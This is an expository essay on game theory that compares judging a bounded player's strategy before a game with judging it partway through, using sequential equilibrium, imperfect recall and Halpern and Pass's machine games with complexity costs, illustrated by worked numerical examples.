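# Judging a bounded player's strategy before the game and from a point inside it

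## Background: two moments at which a strategy can be judged

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Many of these situations unfold in stages, as when a firm enters a market and its rival responds, or when a card player bids and later plays out the hand. A player can choose a complete plan before the first move and judge it again partway through. For a long time theorists had little reason to separate the two occasions, because a player who calculates without effort and forgets nothing will reach the same judgement on both. The judgements can differ when a plan takes effort to maintain or carry out, or when the player's memory fails.

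### Games in stages

The standard model of a game in stages is the extensive game, usually drawn as a tree. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, lists its four components: the players; the terminal histories, which are the complete sequences of actions; a rule for who moves at each point; and the players' preferences over the terminal histories. At some points, chance may pick the branch, with known probabilities. Payoffs, the numbers at the ends of the tree, represent the players' preferences, and each player wants a high payoff on average.

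Players often do not know exactly where in the tree they are, so theorists group a player's decision points into information sets. The player cannot tell apart the points in one set and must act the same way at all of them. A strategy gives one action (or one lottery over actions) for every information set. It covers even decision points that the player will never reach by following it, as *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) points out. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing strategy before play while the others keep theirs.

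### An empty threat

Suppose an entrant decides whether to enter a market and, if it enters, an incumbent either accommodates or fights. In the chapter *Subgame perfection*, the incumbent earns 5 and the entrant 1 if the entrant stays out. If the entrant comes in, both earn 2 when the incumbent accommodates and 0 when it fights.

Entry followed by accommodation is a Nash equilibrium. It is also a Nash equilibrium for the incumbent to plan to fight and the entrant to stay out. Entering would lower the entrant's payoff from 1 to 0, and the incumbent earns 5 whatever response it has planned, since it never has to respond. This remains an equilibrium if the incumbent plans to fight with any probability of at least one half, because entering would then earn the entrant at most 1. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would earn 0 by fighting and 2 by accommodating, so it would not carry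 out its threat. An entrant who works this out will enter.

In the second equilibrium, the entrant stays out only because of the threatened response to entry, which never happens. Theorists therefore test strategies off the path, meaning at points that play reaches with probability zero. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) gives the removal of equilibria that rest on such threats as an example of what these tests are for.

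The best-known test of this kind is in *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982). It requires the decision at every information set to be part of an optimal strategy for the remainder of the game. To apply it, a player needs beliefs about how play reached that information set. In the entry game, the incumbent knows exactly where play stands, so forming these beliefs is trivial. But suppose the entrant could enter with a small plant or a large one, and the incumbent could see only that it had entered. If the entrant's strategy is to stay out, Bayes' rule (the ordinary formula for updating a probability on evidence) gives zero divided by zero for the chance that the plant is small.

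The usual remedy, as the game theorist Milchtaich explains, is to make beliefs part of the solution, alongside strategies. Kreps and Wilson require these beliefs to be consistent. Suppose the entrant sometimes errs, building a small plant with probability 2ε and a large one with probability ε. Bayes' rule then puts the chance that a plant is small at 2/3 for every positive ε, so the belief is still 2/3 in the limit as ε goes to zero. Beliefs are consistent if they arise as a limit in this way, from strategies that give every action some positive probability. Different patterns of error can lead to different limits, so the same strategies can go with several consistent beliefs. On the path of play, however, the strategies and Bayes' rule fix the beliefs, as Kreps and Ramey (1987) say in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*. A sequential equilibrium is a set of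 strategies with consistent beliefs such that each player's strategy is optimal at every information set, whether or not play reaches it.

Battigalli (1997) observes in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* that the limit construction requires players to interpret every surprise as a series of independent mistakes, which is a much stronger assumption than that they respect Bayes' rule.

### The two tests and their names

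In their lecture notes *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) describe the extensive game as a model in which players consider their plans both at the beginning of the game and whenever they have to make a decision. Each of these moments has its own test for judging a strategy.

The ex ante test, applied before play, compares a strategy's expected payoff over all branches of the game tree with that of each alternative, holding the other players' strategies fixed. If no player has an alternative with a higher expected payoff, the strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium. A sequential version also checks each later information set, including those off the path of play, but allows only changes that leave the other branches as they were. For this version, Halpern and Pass picture players who commit to a strategy before the game, but choose one that stays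 optimal even at information sets they do not expect to reach.

The ex post test compares the ways a player can continue from an information set, assuming that play has reached it and given the player's beliefs about the past. It counts only what can still happen, so it ignores any effect that a change of strategy would have on branches that play has already left. Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if it passes this test at every information set that it reaches with positive probability.

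Halpern and Pass call the ex post test "interim", and Battigalli writes of a decision maker's "interim incentives" to deviate. Elsewhere in economics, "ex post" often refers to the stage at which all uncertainty has gone. Here, the ex post test applies earlier, when play has reached the point in question but the outcome is still open and the player may not know for certain what has happened so far.

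The two tests use the same payoffs at the ends of the tree and differ only in which branches count. The difference therefore doesn't come from a change in preferences, as it does when a person plans to save but would rather spend once payday comes.

### Why the tests agree in the standard case

Let b be a player's strategy and X one of that player's information sets. Write P(X) for the probability that play reaches X under b, U(b | X) for the expected payoff given that it does, and U(b | not X) for the expected payoff given that it does not. The payoff before play then splits in two:

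U(b) = P(X) · U(b | X) + (1 − P(X)) · U(b | not X)

Now let b′ be a strategy that departs from b only from X onwards. Since the two agree until play gets to X, P(X) is the same for both. If the change also leaves alone everything that happens when play misses X, then the second term is the same for both, and subtracting gives

U(b′) − U(b) = P(X) · [U(b′ | X) − U(b | X)]

The bracket is the ex post gain, and the left-hand side is the ex ante gain. They have the same sign when P(X) is positive. Piccione and Rubinstein write out this split in their appendix, and one of the main proofs in Halpern and Pass's *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2018) depends on it.

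Suppose a clerk has one file to deal with. With probability 3/4 the file is routine and she earns 6. With probability 1/4 it is difficult, which she can see, and she can either guess, for a payoff of 4, or work out the answer, for a payoff of 8. Before the file arrives, the expected payoff is 5.5 if she plans to guess (4.5 from routine files plus 1 from difficult ones) and 6.5 if she plans to work out the answer. The gain from working it out is therefore 1 before the file arrives, a quarter of the gain of 4 once she sees that the file is difficult.

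An ideal player has perfect recall, which guarantees that the change leaves the other branches alone. Perfect recall means that all the points in any one information set follow the same sequence of the player's own information sets and actions. If an information set Y can follow X, then some point in Y comes after X, so by perfect recall every point in Y does. Changing what happens at Y therefore affects only branches that pass through X.

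The argument also works in reverse, from an ex ante gain to an ex post one. The player's first move may come at any of several information sets, depending on chance and the opponents. With perfect recall, no play passes through two of these sets, and nothing the player does affects the probability of reaching any of them. The ex ante gain from changing strategy is therefore the sum, over these sets, of the probability of reaching each one times the ex post gain there. If the sum is positive, at least one term must be positive, so the player would also want to change strategy at some information set that play reaches with positive probability. Thus, with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal before play if and only if it is time consistent, a result that Piccione and Rubinstein describe as well known.

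All of this requires P(X) to be positive. If P(X) is zero, the ex ante gain is zero no matter how large the bracket is. This is the case for the incumbent who plans to fight, who would gain 2 ex post by accommodating but nothing ex ante. Sequential equilibrium handles this case by applying the test directly at X, using beliefs specified there.

For a lone decision maker with perfect recall, it hardly matters whether a strategy is judged before the game or from a point inside it. Battigalli notes that any optimal strategy has an equivalent that acts identically at every point the strategy reaches and is optimal at every information set. The player can therefore repair the plan off the path without changing anything observable. With an opponent, the repair can lower the player's payoff. When the incumbent replaces "fight" with "accommodate", its payoff against an entrant who stays out is still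 5, but the entrant no longer has a reason to stay out, and the incumbent ends up with 2.

### Where the argument breaks

Suppose the clerk can work out difficult files only with a longer manual, which takes 2 off her payoff on every file, routine or not. With a difficult file on the desk, she wants the manual, because it gives her 8 − 2 = 6 and guessing gives her 4. Before the file arrives, she should not want it. The manual gains her 2 a quarter of the time and loses her 2 the other three quarters, so her expected payoff falls from 5.5 to 4.5. The manual lowers the second term of the split, which the ex post test ignores. If the deduction applied only to difficult files, the manual would also raise her expected payoff before play, by 0.5, and the two tests would agree again.

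Such costs arise naturally in machine games, where each player chooses a machine and loses utility for its complexity. Halpern and Pass discuss a player who uses a simple machine because a larger one is not worth its cost over all inputs. Once the machine has read an input on which the larger one does better, they write, the player "arguably does not care" what the larger one would have cost on the other input.

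Forgetting causes a similar problem, even without any cost. Suppose the clerk sees the file in the morning and can either close it at once, for a payoff of 3, or send it on for stamping. By the time she stamps it, she has forgotten which kind it was, so the two stamping points form a single information set. A red stamp pays 6 on a routine file and 4 on a difficult one; a blue stamp pays 2 and 8. Her best plan is to send on both kinds and stamp red, which is worth 5.5. On a morning when the file is difficult, though, she would prefer to stamp it blue that afternoon, for 8 instead of 4. But because the stamping points share an information set, she cannot change her strategy for difficult files there without also changing it for routine ones. If she switches to blue and still sends on both kinds, the plan is worth only 3.5.

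She may also be unable to carry out such a change. Battigalli doubts that it makes sense to plan a deviation for a later moment when the player will have no sign that the plan has changed. Some players have worse memories than the clerk, such as a driver who cannot tell whether he has already passed an exit. For them, even the probabilities in the split must be assigned with care.

One response to players who forget is to exclude them from the theory. Reinhard Selten argued in 1975 that game theory deals with absolutely rational decision makers whose reasoning and memory are unlimited, so a game between individuals must have perfect recall. Halpern and Pass reject this, and remark that most people in the middle of a hand of bridge cannot recall the complete bidding. A forgetful player can also be a team. Battigalli recounts that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated a bridge partnership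 as one player who forgets, because neither partner sees the other's cards.

If we admit players like these, it matters when they decide. In a reply to commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) asked whether players have a planning stage at all or decide only as they act. We can leave that question open when computation is free and recall is perfect. For the clerk, we have to say which of the two tests should govern, because in both of her troubled cases, seeing a difficult file would make her want to abandon the plan that was best before the file arrived.

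## Describing the player: machines, memory and what a strategy costs

Before running either test on the clerk, we have to write down which plans she can carry out and what each one costs her. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes two traditions. Rubinstein began the first, which charges a player for costly computation. Abraham Neyman began the second, which limits how much computation a player can do but doesn't charge for it.

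Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, use a bet to show why a player's payoff should account for the computation a strategy requires. A player sees a large odd number and can say whether it is prime, winning $2 for a right answer and losing $1,000 for a wrong one, or take $1 instead of answering. Under ordinary game theory, the player should work out the answer, however long the number is. Most people would take the dollar once the number got long enough, because the extra dollar for a right answer would no longer be worth the effort of the calculation.

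### The parts of a machine game

The model that Halpern and Pass propose starts from the Bayesian game, in which chance gives each player some private information, called a type, and each player then makes one move. The clerk's type is the kind of file she receives. In a Bayesian machine game, the player chooses a machine and the machine makes the move. To specify such a game, one has to list:

- the players;
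- their possible types, with a probability for each combination;
- the machines they may choose from;
- a complexity function for each player;
- a utility function for each player.

The machines are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and some tapes of symbols. At each step, a fixed table called the transition function takes the current state and the symbols under the machine's heads, and gives the next state, the symbols to write and the direction each head moves. The input tape holds the player's type. When the machine halts, its output is the player's action. Machines may also toss coins, and Halpern and Pass call the type and the results of the tosses together the "view".

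The complexity function C gives a number C(M, v) for each machine M and view v. This might be the number of steps M takes on v, the amount of tape it uses or the length of its program. It depends on the view because the same program can be quick on one input and slow on another. A machine that looks for prime factors by trying 3, 5, 7 and so on finishes almost at once if its input is a multiple of 3, but may run for a long time if its input is prime.

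The utility function determines how complexity affects a player. Player i's utility has the form uᵢ(t, a, c), where t lists all the players' types, a their machines' outputs and c their machines' complexities. Often the function simply deducts an amount for the player's own complexity from the payoff, but utility can also depend on the complexity of other players' machines. Halpern and Pass give the example of the quiz show *Jeopardy*, where a contestant who thinks for longer is more likely to be right but may lose the race to the buzzer, so each contestant's utility also depends on the running times of the others' machines.

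A player's expected utility is their average utility over types and coin tosses. The ex ante test and Nash equilibrium work as before, with the listed machines in place of strategies.

### Choosing what to remember

The information sets of an ordinary extensive game are part of its description, but in a machine game they depend on which machine the player chooses. Halpern and Pass treat every step of the computation as a move, so even a game with a single visible action has many points at which a player might want to change plans. For example, a player who planned a long calculation may learn enough halfway through to stop.

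Each state q of the chosen machine has an information set, which contains every history of the computation that ends with the machine in q. The state is meant to represent everything the player knows at that moment. A Turing machine could also store information on its work tape, but Halpern and Pass leave the tape out for simplicity, and remark that adding the symbols under the heads would not affect their results. Because each state belongs to a particular machine M, the full label of an information set is the pair (M, q). A player who switches machines therefore also changes information sets.

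Suppose the forgetful clerk with her red and blue stamps can now choose between two machines. One enters the same stamping state after either kind of file, so it can do no better than her old plan of stamping everything red, which is worth 5.5. The other has a separate stamping state for each kind, so it can stamp routine files red and difficult ones blue, which is worth 3/4 · 6 + 1/4 · 8 = 6.5. She should choose the second machine if the extra state reduces her payoff by less than 1. If it reduces her payoff by more than 1, she does better to forget, and this is the sense in which Halpern and Pass say that a player can rationally choose to forget.

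For games with several visible moves, Halpern and Pass distinguish forgetting something from never having learned it. They begin with an underlying game of perfect recall, whose information sets show what a player with a complete memory could tell apart. A machine can merge these sets by forgetting, but it cannot split them. To reproduce a standard game of imperfect recall, the modeller can make using memory greatly reduce the player's utility, or offer only machines that are in the same state at the points the player is supposed to confuse.

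Reducing a player's payoff for using memory can change what counts as an equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. In the version that Halpern and Pass use, each gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player −5. They play N rounds, and the payoff in round m is multiplied by δᵐ, where δ is between 1/2 and 1. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2δᴺ over cooperating throughout.

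A machine has to count rounds to defect only in the last one, though. With δ = 0.9 and 20 rounds, defecting then gains about 0.24, so counting isn't worthwhile if using memory reduces the player's payoff by 0.25. Halpern and Pass show that no memoryless machine can do better against tit for tat than tit for tat itself does, so both players using it is a Nash equilibrium. Over 10 rounds, the gain is about 0.70, which makes counting worthwhile.

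Tit for tat counts as memoryless if the machine receives the opponent's last move as an input. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) uses simpler machines, in which the action depends only on the current state, and tit for tat then needs two states. A strategy's complexity therefore depends partly on the kind of machine that runs it.

### Where a cost falls

The clerk who guesses on difficult files considers changing her strategy at one point only, so that she works out the answer once she sees that a file is difficult. Suppose this takes 8 more steps and 4 more states than guessing. The table shows how much the change adds to her costs under five ways of charging, with rates set so that it adds 2 on a difficult file in every case.

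| What the clerk pays for | Price | Added cost, difficult file | Added cost, routine file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | 0.25 per step | 2 | 0 |
| States in the whole machine | 0.5 per state | 2 | 2 |
| States held over 10 periods | 0.05 per state per period | 2 | 2 |
| Using any machine but her usual one | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing machines when a difficult file appears | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A cost is local if a change made at one point can alter it only on branches that pass through that point, and global if the change can alter it on other branches too. In the table, the costs with a zero in the last column are local. The clerk's long manual, described earlier, was a global cost.

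Halpern and Pass write (M, q, M′) for the machine that runs like M until it reaches state q and like M′ from then on. They call a complexity function C local if C(M, v) = C((M, q, M′), v) for every such combination and every view v on which M does not reach q. Running time and the amount of tape used are both local, because they depend only on what the machine does on the path that play takes.

The table lists a charge for states as global because the clerk has to acquire them before she knows which file is coming. The charge becomes local if the number of states cannot change. Halpern and Pass compare the states to hardware and the transition function to software, and think it reasonable to assume that a player in the middle of a game can reprogram the machine but not acquire new hardware. If the clerk's machine already had four spare states, she could use them for difficult files without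 increasing the charge on routine ones.

Halpern and Pass let complexity represent the effort of finding or adopting a new strategy, so the familiar machine has no cost and any other machine has one. This cost is local if the clerk incurs it only when a difficult file makes her switch machines, but it also applies to routine files if she incurs it by adopting a new machine at the outset.

Buying and renting computing power differ in a similar way. *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, by Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, describes two players preparing for a computer chess match with a $100,000 prize. Each can buy a basic program for $10,000 or an advanced one for $50,000. The advanced program raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points and Black's by 42, whatever the opponent buys. The upgrade costs $40,000 and is worth $38,000 to White and $42,000 to Black, so only Black buys it.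 The price is a global cost because it is the same however the match goes. If the players instead rented computers by the hour, their costs would depend on the course of play. The paper's model excludes that case because it allows a player's cost to depend only on that player's own strategy.

The fee per state per period comes from Rubinstein, whose players pay it for every state they keep, however often they use that state. Once play is under way, this fee differs from a single charge for the whole machine. After five of the ten periods, the clerk has paid half of the 2 that her four extra states cost, so dropping them would save her only 1. In a game that never ends, the remaining fees never run down. In *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, Muhammad and Joseph (2026) study such a game and set utility equal to the long-run average payoff minus λ times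 the number of states, where λ is the cost of maintaining one state.

With so many possible costs to choose from, a modeller could justify almost any behaviour. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that, for any strategies machines can compute, one can set the costs of all the alternatives so high that no player would want to deviate. They defend this by arguing that people do stick with strategies they know are suboptimal because changing is a bother. Still, such an explanation is stronger if there is separate evidence for the cost.

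In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea paid people to follow rules such as "choose x until you see a, then switch to y" and then measured how much they would pay to avoid following each rule again. People would pay to avoid an added state, and about half as much to avoid an added transition (another event to watch for and respond to). They did not seem to simplify rules that contained redundant states, although theorists usually assume they would. If a rule ended in a state with nothing further to track, the amount people would pay to avoid it fell by about as much as if a state had been removed, an effect that a simple count of states would miss. Because people priced each rule as a whole, before seeing the events they would have to respond to, we can't use these figures to work out how the cost divides between branches.

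Halpern and Pass suggested testing their account of tit for tat by showing players how many rounds remain. Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tried something similar in a different task, where the best procedure required people to keep track of past events. Most people used simpler procedures with fewer states, which often gave them worse results. When a computer tracked and organized the events for them, they switched to the optimal procedure. This supports the idea that people choose simpler procedures because remembering takes effort.

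### A game with no equilibrium

Some charges for using a machine leave a game without any Nash equilibrium. Halpern and Pass give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass subtract ε, which can be any positive amount, from a player's payoff for using a machine that randomizes. They subtract nothing for a machine that always plays the same move.

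Suppose a player randomizes in equilibrium. Before the charge ε, the player's expected payoff is an average of what the individual moves would earn against the opponent's strategy. At least one of those moves must do as well as the average, so the player would do better by always playing it and avoiding the charge. So in equilibrium neither player randomizes. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them is not winning and could do better by switching to the move that beats the other's. Therefore no pair of machines is in equilibrium. For example, if both players choose each move with equal probability, each earns −ε and could earn 0 by always playing rock. An opponent who expects rock will play paper, the first player will then switch to scissors, and the cycle continues.

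Halpern and Pass recommend the move that beats the opponent's most likely move, but this is not always the best reply. Against someone who plays rock 41% of the time, paper 19% and scissors 40%, playing paper earns 0.01 on average and playing rock earns 0.21. Their argument still holds, because it depends only on there being some fixed move that does as well as the mixture.

An equilibrium can fail to exist even when randomizing does not directly reduce a player's payoff. Halpern and Pass also consider a version in which computation reduces the payoff only after the first 10,000 steps. The three fixed moves stay within this limit, so any equilibrium among machines that stay within it would also be an equilibrium of the ordinary game. The ordinary game's only equilibrium plays each move with probability 1/3. These machines cannot do that, because a machine that tosses a fair coin at most T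 times can give a move only a probability of the form m/2ᵀ, with m a whole number. A player whose machine exceeds the limit would do better with a fixed move, as before.

Free machines can come extremely close, though. One of them tosses the coin twice and plays rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads. On two tails, it repeats the process. If it still has no result after 10,000 tosses, it stops and plays rock. Its choice is so nearly even that an opponent can gain only a minute amount by exploiting it. Halpern and Pass suggest that such approximate equilibria can be a useful guide to play.

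Ben-Sasson and colleagues avoid the problem by making the cost of a mixture the average of the costs of its strategies, so randomizing adds no cost of its own. Because their games also have finitely many strategies, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass prove a similar result for players who can randomize over a finite set of deterministic machines at no cost, provided there are finitely many types and the probabilities and payoffs are computable. They note that costless randomizing makes sense if a mixture describes what other players believe about someone who actually uses a single machine. It is less convincing if the player has to generate the random choice.

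### What the player gets for free

In a machine game, running a machine has a cost for the player, but choosing one does not. Halpern and Pass assume that players know what every machine would cost and how well it would do, and that they can find the best one without effort. Computing beliefs has no cost either. Rubinstein also leaves out the cost of working out which rule is best. Ignoring the cost of choosing suits players with long experience of the game, who have learned how the machines behave on the inputs that matter.

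Charging for computation can give strange results when a player reconsiders. Take a version of the bet on primes in which the number is odd and lies between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹. A right answer pays 2, a wrong one loses 1,000, and declining pays 1. Testing the number costs 2, while giving a fixed answer costs nothing. Before seeing the number, the player does best to decline. Testing would leave the player with 0, and always answering "not prime" would lose about 27 on average, since roughly 3% of the odd numbers in this range are prime. Yet for any particular number, there is a machine that prints the right answer without testing anything and earns 2, so that machine is the best choice when judged after the number appears.

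The player could pick it out only by already knowing whether the number is prime. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this and suggest treating "prime" and "not prime" as two possible states of the world and giving the player a probability for each. If the player still thinks there is a 3% chance that the number is prime, declining is again the best choice. An ex post test therefore needs a description of what the player has worked out by that point, or it may show gains that no real player could find.

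The model can include uncertainty about running times in the same way. But the player would then need, say, the probability that a certain machine halts within 10,000 steps, and calculating that takes computation too. Real players may also have trouble thinking of their options, like a chess player searching for an interesting line. Halpern and Pass were exploring a model in which a player starts with a few well-understood machines, one of which is for thinking. Running it may turn up new machines or better estimates of the costs of the old ones. The player could stop and act at any time, or go back to thinking.

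## Running both tests at a point inside the game

Once we have written down the machines and their costs, we can stop a machine partway through its run and ask whether the player would rather finish with a different one. Halpern and Pass do this one state at a time. For a player whose machine is M, the steps are:

1. Pick a state q of M.
2. Pick a replacement M′ and form (M, q, M′), the machine that runs like M until it reaches q and like M′ from then on.
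3. Work out how likely each history leading to q is, given that M has reached q.
4. With those probabilities, compare the expected payoff of M with that of (M, q, M′), keeping the other players' machines as they are.

M fails the test if some permitted replacement does better at some state. The ex ante and ex post tests follow these steps and differ only in which replacements they permit.

### Joining two machines

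The second step needs care because a machine has only one set of instructions for each state. Suppose the clerk's machine M uses a state r to read along a file's reference number, one digit at a time, and enters q at the end. The replacement M′ starts at q and also uses r, but to step back towards the first digit. The combined machine can't use r for both, because if r steps forward, the machine doesn't follow M′ after q, and if r steps back, it departs from M before reaching q.

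Halpern and Pass call a state like r troublesome, and they allow the combination only if M and M′ have the same instructions at every troublesome state. A similar problem arises if M′ reuses a state that M enters only on branches that miss q. Different instructions there would change what happens on those branches, but a switch at q should not affect them. The modeller can avoid both problems by giving M′ states with new names, although this makes the combined machine larger, which may lower the player's utility.

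The combined machine must also be one the player is allowed to choose. The complexity function assigns a complexity to the machine as a whole, so a change at q can raise the complexity on inputs that never lead to q.

### What the player believes at q

Several inputs may lead to the same state. Suppose a quarter of the clerk's files are difficult and another eighth are damaged, and M enters q for both kinds. M then reaches q with probability 3/8, so at q the clerk should assign probability 2/3 to the file being difficult and 1/3 to its being damaged. A replacement that gains 3 on difficult files and loses 3 on damaged ones has an expected gain of 2 − 1 = 1 at q.

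A machine can also return to a state it has visited before. If M passes through q once for each digit of a three-digit number, three histories end in q. Given that M reaches q, each of the three is certain to occur, so their probabilities add up to 3. Halpern and Pass accept this because they define the belief in a history as the probability that play passes through it, rather than the probability that play is there now. They compute payoffs using only the first visit on each branch, and the probabilities of these first visits add up to 1. In effect, the player switches the first time M reaches q. A player who might reconsider on a later visit, without knowing which visit it was, would need different beliefs.

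Halpern and Pass adapt Kreps and Wilson's method to handle states that M never reaches on the inputs that occur. They use a sequence of machines that move to the wrong state less and less often.

The costs of these machines need not approach the cost of M. If randomizing has a fixed cost, every machine in the sequence incurs it, however rare its errors, but an M that never randomizes does not. Requiring the costs to converge would leave no usable sequence for such an M. Halpern and Pass also think the requirement is unreasonable if the errors represent faults in a machine's operation.

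### The two definitions

Halpern and Pass call (M, q, M′) a local variant of M if it has the same complexity as M on every view that does not reach q. The term applies to individual changes, so a player who faces a global cost, such as a charge for states, may still have some local variants.

U(M | q) is the player's expected payoff from M given that M reaches q, under the beliefs just described. We consider a profile of machines, one for each player, and beliefs that fit it.

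- The profile is an **interim sequential equilibrium** if U(M | q) ≥ U((M, q, M′) | q) for every player, every state q of that player's machine M, and every replacement M′ for which the combined machine exists and is allowed.
- It is an **ex ante sequential equilibrium** if the same inequality holds whenever (M, q, M′) is also a local variant of M.

The first definition applies the ex post test at every state, and the second applies the sequential version of the ex ante test. The second is easier to satisfy because it requires checking fewer changes, so every interim sequential equilibrium is also an ex ante sequential equilibrium.

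At the start state, the two definitions allow the same changes. Every view passes through the start, so there are no other branches whose cost could change, and every machine counts as a local variant. Switching there means choosing a different machine before play, so both definitions include the ordinary comparison of whole strategies, and every equilibrium of either kind is a Nash equilibrium.

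This makes the machine version simpler in one respect than Halpern and Pass's version for ordinary games with forgetful players. In those games, a strategy can pass the check at each information set separately and still not be a Nash equilibrium, so they also check changes made at several sets together. This extra check is unnecessary in a machine game because a single change at the start state can rewrite the whole machine.

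### A game with two inputs

Halpern and Pass give an example with one player, whose input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The player can choose only between two machines, M0 and M1.

Both machines read the input in state q0, then move to q1 if it is 0 and to q2 if it is 1. From q2, both write a 1, move to q4, write another 1 and halt. They differ at q1. M0 halts there without writing anything. M1 writes a 0, moves to an extra state q3, writes another 0 and halts. (In their preprint, Halpern and Pass have M1 enter q3 from q2, a slip that they corrected in the published version.)

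The payoff before costs is 2 for a blank output on either input, 3 for writing 00 on input 0, and 4 for writing 11 on input 1. Any other output gives −6 on input 0 and −2 on input 1, but neither machine produces one. M0 has no cost, and M1 costs 0.75 on either input.

| Machine | Payoff on input 0 | Payoff on input 1 | Expected payoff before play |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| M1 | 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 | 4 − 0.75 = 3.25 | 2.75 |

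At state q0 of M0, the only alternative is to use M1 from the beginning, which lowers the expected payoff from 3 to 2.75. M0 is therefore the best choice before play, and the only Nash equilibrium of this one-player game. At q2 and q4, M1 has the same instructions as M0, so switching there changes nothing.

At q1, the player knows that the input is 0. Running M0 up to q1 and M1 from there gives a machine that writes 00 on input 0 and 11 on input 1. This machine is M1, so using it lowers the payoff by 0.75. Given that play has reached q1, the payoff is 2 with M0 and 2.25 with the combined machine. The player prefers to switch, so M0 is not an interim sequential equilibrium.

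M0 is still an ex ante sequential equilibrium. On input 1, which never leads to q1, the switch raises the machine's complexity from 0 to 0.75. The combined machine is therefore not a local variant, and the ex ante test does not permit it. M0 passes at q1 because there is no other machine to switch to, so the only comparison it could fail is the one at the start state.

M1 fails both tests at the start, where the player would prefer M0. A player with M1 has no reason to switch at q1, since going back to M0 would lower the payoff from 2.25 to 2. At q2, the player might regret having paid for q3, but switching would not recover the money. A machine that runs M1 up to q2 and M0 from there still writes 00 on input 0, so it is M1 again and still costs 0.75. Since M0 fails at q1 and M1 fails at q0, the game has no interim sequential equilibrium.

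Halpern and Pass designed the example to resemble a game of forgetting by Piccione and Rubinstein. In that earlier game, the corresponding switch would require the player to act differently at two points that the player cannot tell apart. In Halpern and Pass's example, the switch adds the new state q3, which changes what the player can tell apart, so the result is an ordinary machine.

### A gain at one point against a cost on every branch

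The same comparison applies to any change that helps at one point and costs something everywhere. Let p be the probability that M reaches q. Suppose the change raises the payoff by g, before costs, when play reaches q, and adds a cost c on every branch. If play reaches q, the change is worth g − c. If play misses q, the player just loses c. Before play, the change is therefore worth

p(g − c) + (1 − p)(−c) = pg − c

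A player deciding before play should make the change if pg is greater than c. A player who has already reached q should make it if g is greater than c. The two judgements differ when c lies between pg and g.

In the two-input game, writing 00 instead of nothing raises the payoff on input 0 from 2 to 3, so g = 1. The probability of input 0 is 0.5 and the cost is 0.75. Since 0.75 lies between 0.5 and 1, the two judgements differ. The change is worth 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 before play and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 at q1, which matches the differences in the table. The player would want M1 from the start if the cost were below 0.5, and would not want it even at q1 if the cost were above 1.

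Both tests count the full cost at q, because the player there still incurs the cost of the combined machine. The ex post test leaves out only the cost on branches that play can no longer reach, which averages (1 − p)c.

The two judgements disagree over a range of costs of width (1 − p)g, where p is the probability of reaching the point and g is the gain there. For a given gain, the range is therefore widest at points that play rarely reaches. Suppose one file in a hundred is difficult, and a special procedure gains 100 on it. Before she sees a file, the clerk should not keep the procedure available if doing so costs more than 1 per file. With a difficult file in front of her, she would want it at any cost below 100.

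Simplifying the more capable machine loses g at q and saves c on every branch, so the player should simplify before play if c exceeds pg. When c lies between pg and g, a player without the extra capability wants it at q, and a player who has it wants to drop it before play. If these are the only two machines, neither is an interim sequential equilibrium, as in the two-input game.

As with the clerk's manual, the disagreement disappears if the cost falls only on branches through q. If the player could wait until a 0 appeared before incurring the 0.75 cost of the extra state, that plan would be worth (2.25 + 4)/2 = 3.125 before play, more than the 3 that M0 earns. But if the player has to acquire q3 before seeing the input, a player who has chosen M0 and then sees a 0 may be unable to make the switch that is better by the ex post test. The significance of a disagreement between the tests therefore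 depends partly on what the player could do at q.

A change can lose different amounts on different branches. If it loses a on branches through q and an average of b on the others, it is worth p(g − a) − (1 − p)b before play and g − a at q. If a is small and b is large, the change can therefore look very good at q and very bad before play.

### A game that allows every machine

Halpern and Pass also describe a game that has no interim equilibrium even though the player may choose any Turing machine, not just one of two as in the two-input game. The player is asked for information that is too long for a low-complexity machine to hold in full, though such a machine can hold half of it.

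The game uses an incompressible string x of n bits, which means that x has no description shorter than n bits. The length of a string's shortest description is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Incompressible strings exist for every n, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter descriptions. The string x is fixed as part of the game, and the player does not receive it as input.

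The input is a number t, written in binary, which picks out one position in x, and all n positions are equally likely. If n were 8, for example, the input would be three bits long, with 000 for the first position and 111 for the last. The player can do one of two things:

- answer with the bit of x at position t, which pays 10 if the machine's complexity is at most 2;
- give up by repeating the first bit of the input, which pays 0 if the machine's complexity is 1.

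A wrong answer brings a loss so large that no machine should risk it. Halpern and Pass make the loss infinite and note that a large finite one would do. For example, a loss of 10n is enough. Each position has probability 1/n, so a single wrong answer lowers the expected payoff by 10, while the right answers at all the other positions together add slightly less than 10.

Only one machine, G, has complexity 1. It reads the first bit of the input, moves to state b0 or b1 depending on that bit, repeats the bit and halts. All other machines have complexity 2 if they are below a size limit and 3 if they are above it. For the argument to work, the limit must exclude every machine that can answer correctly at all n positions.

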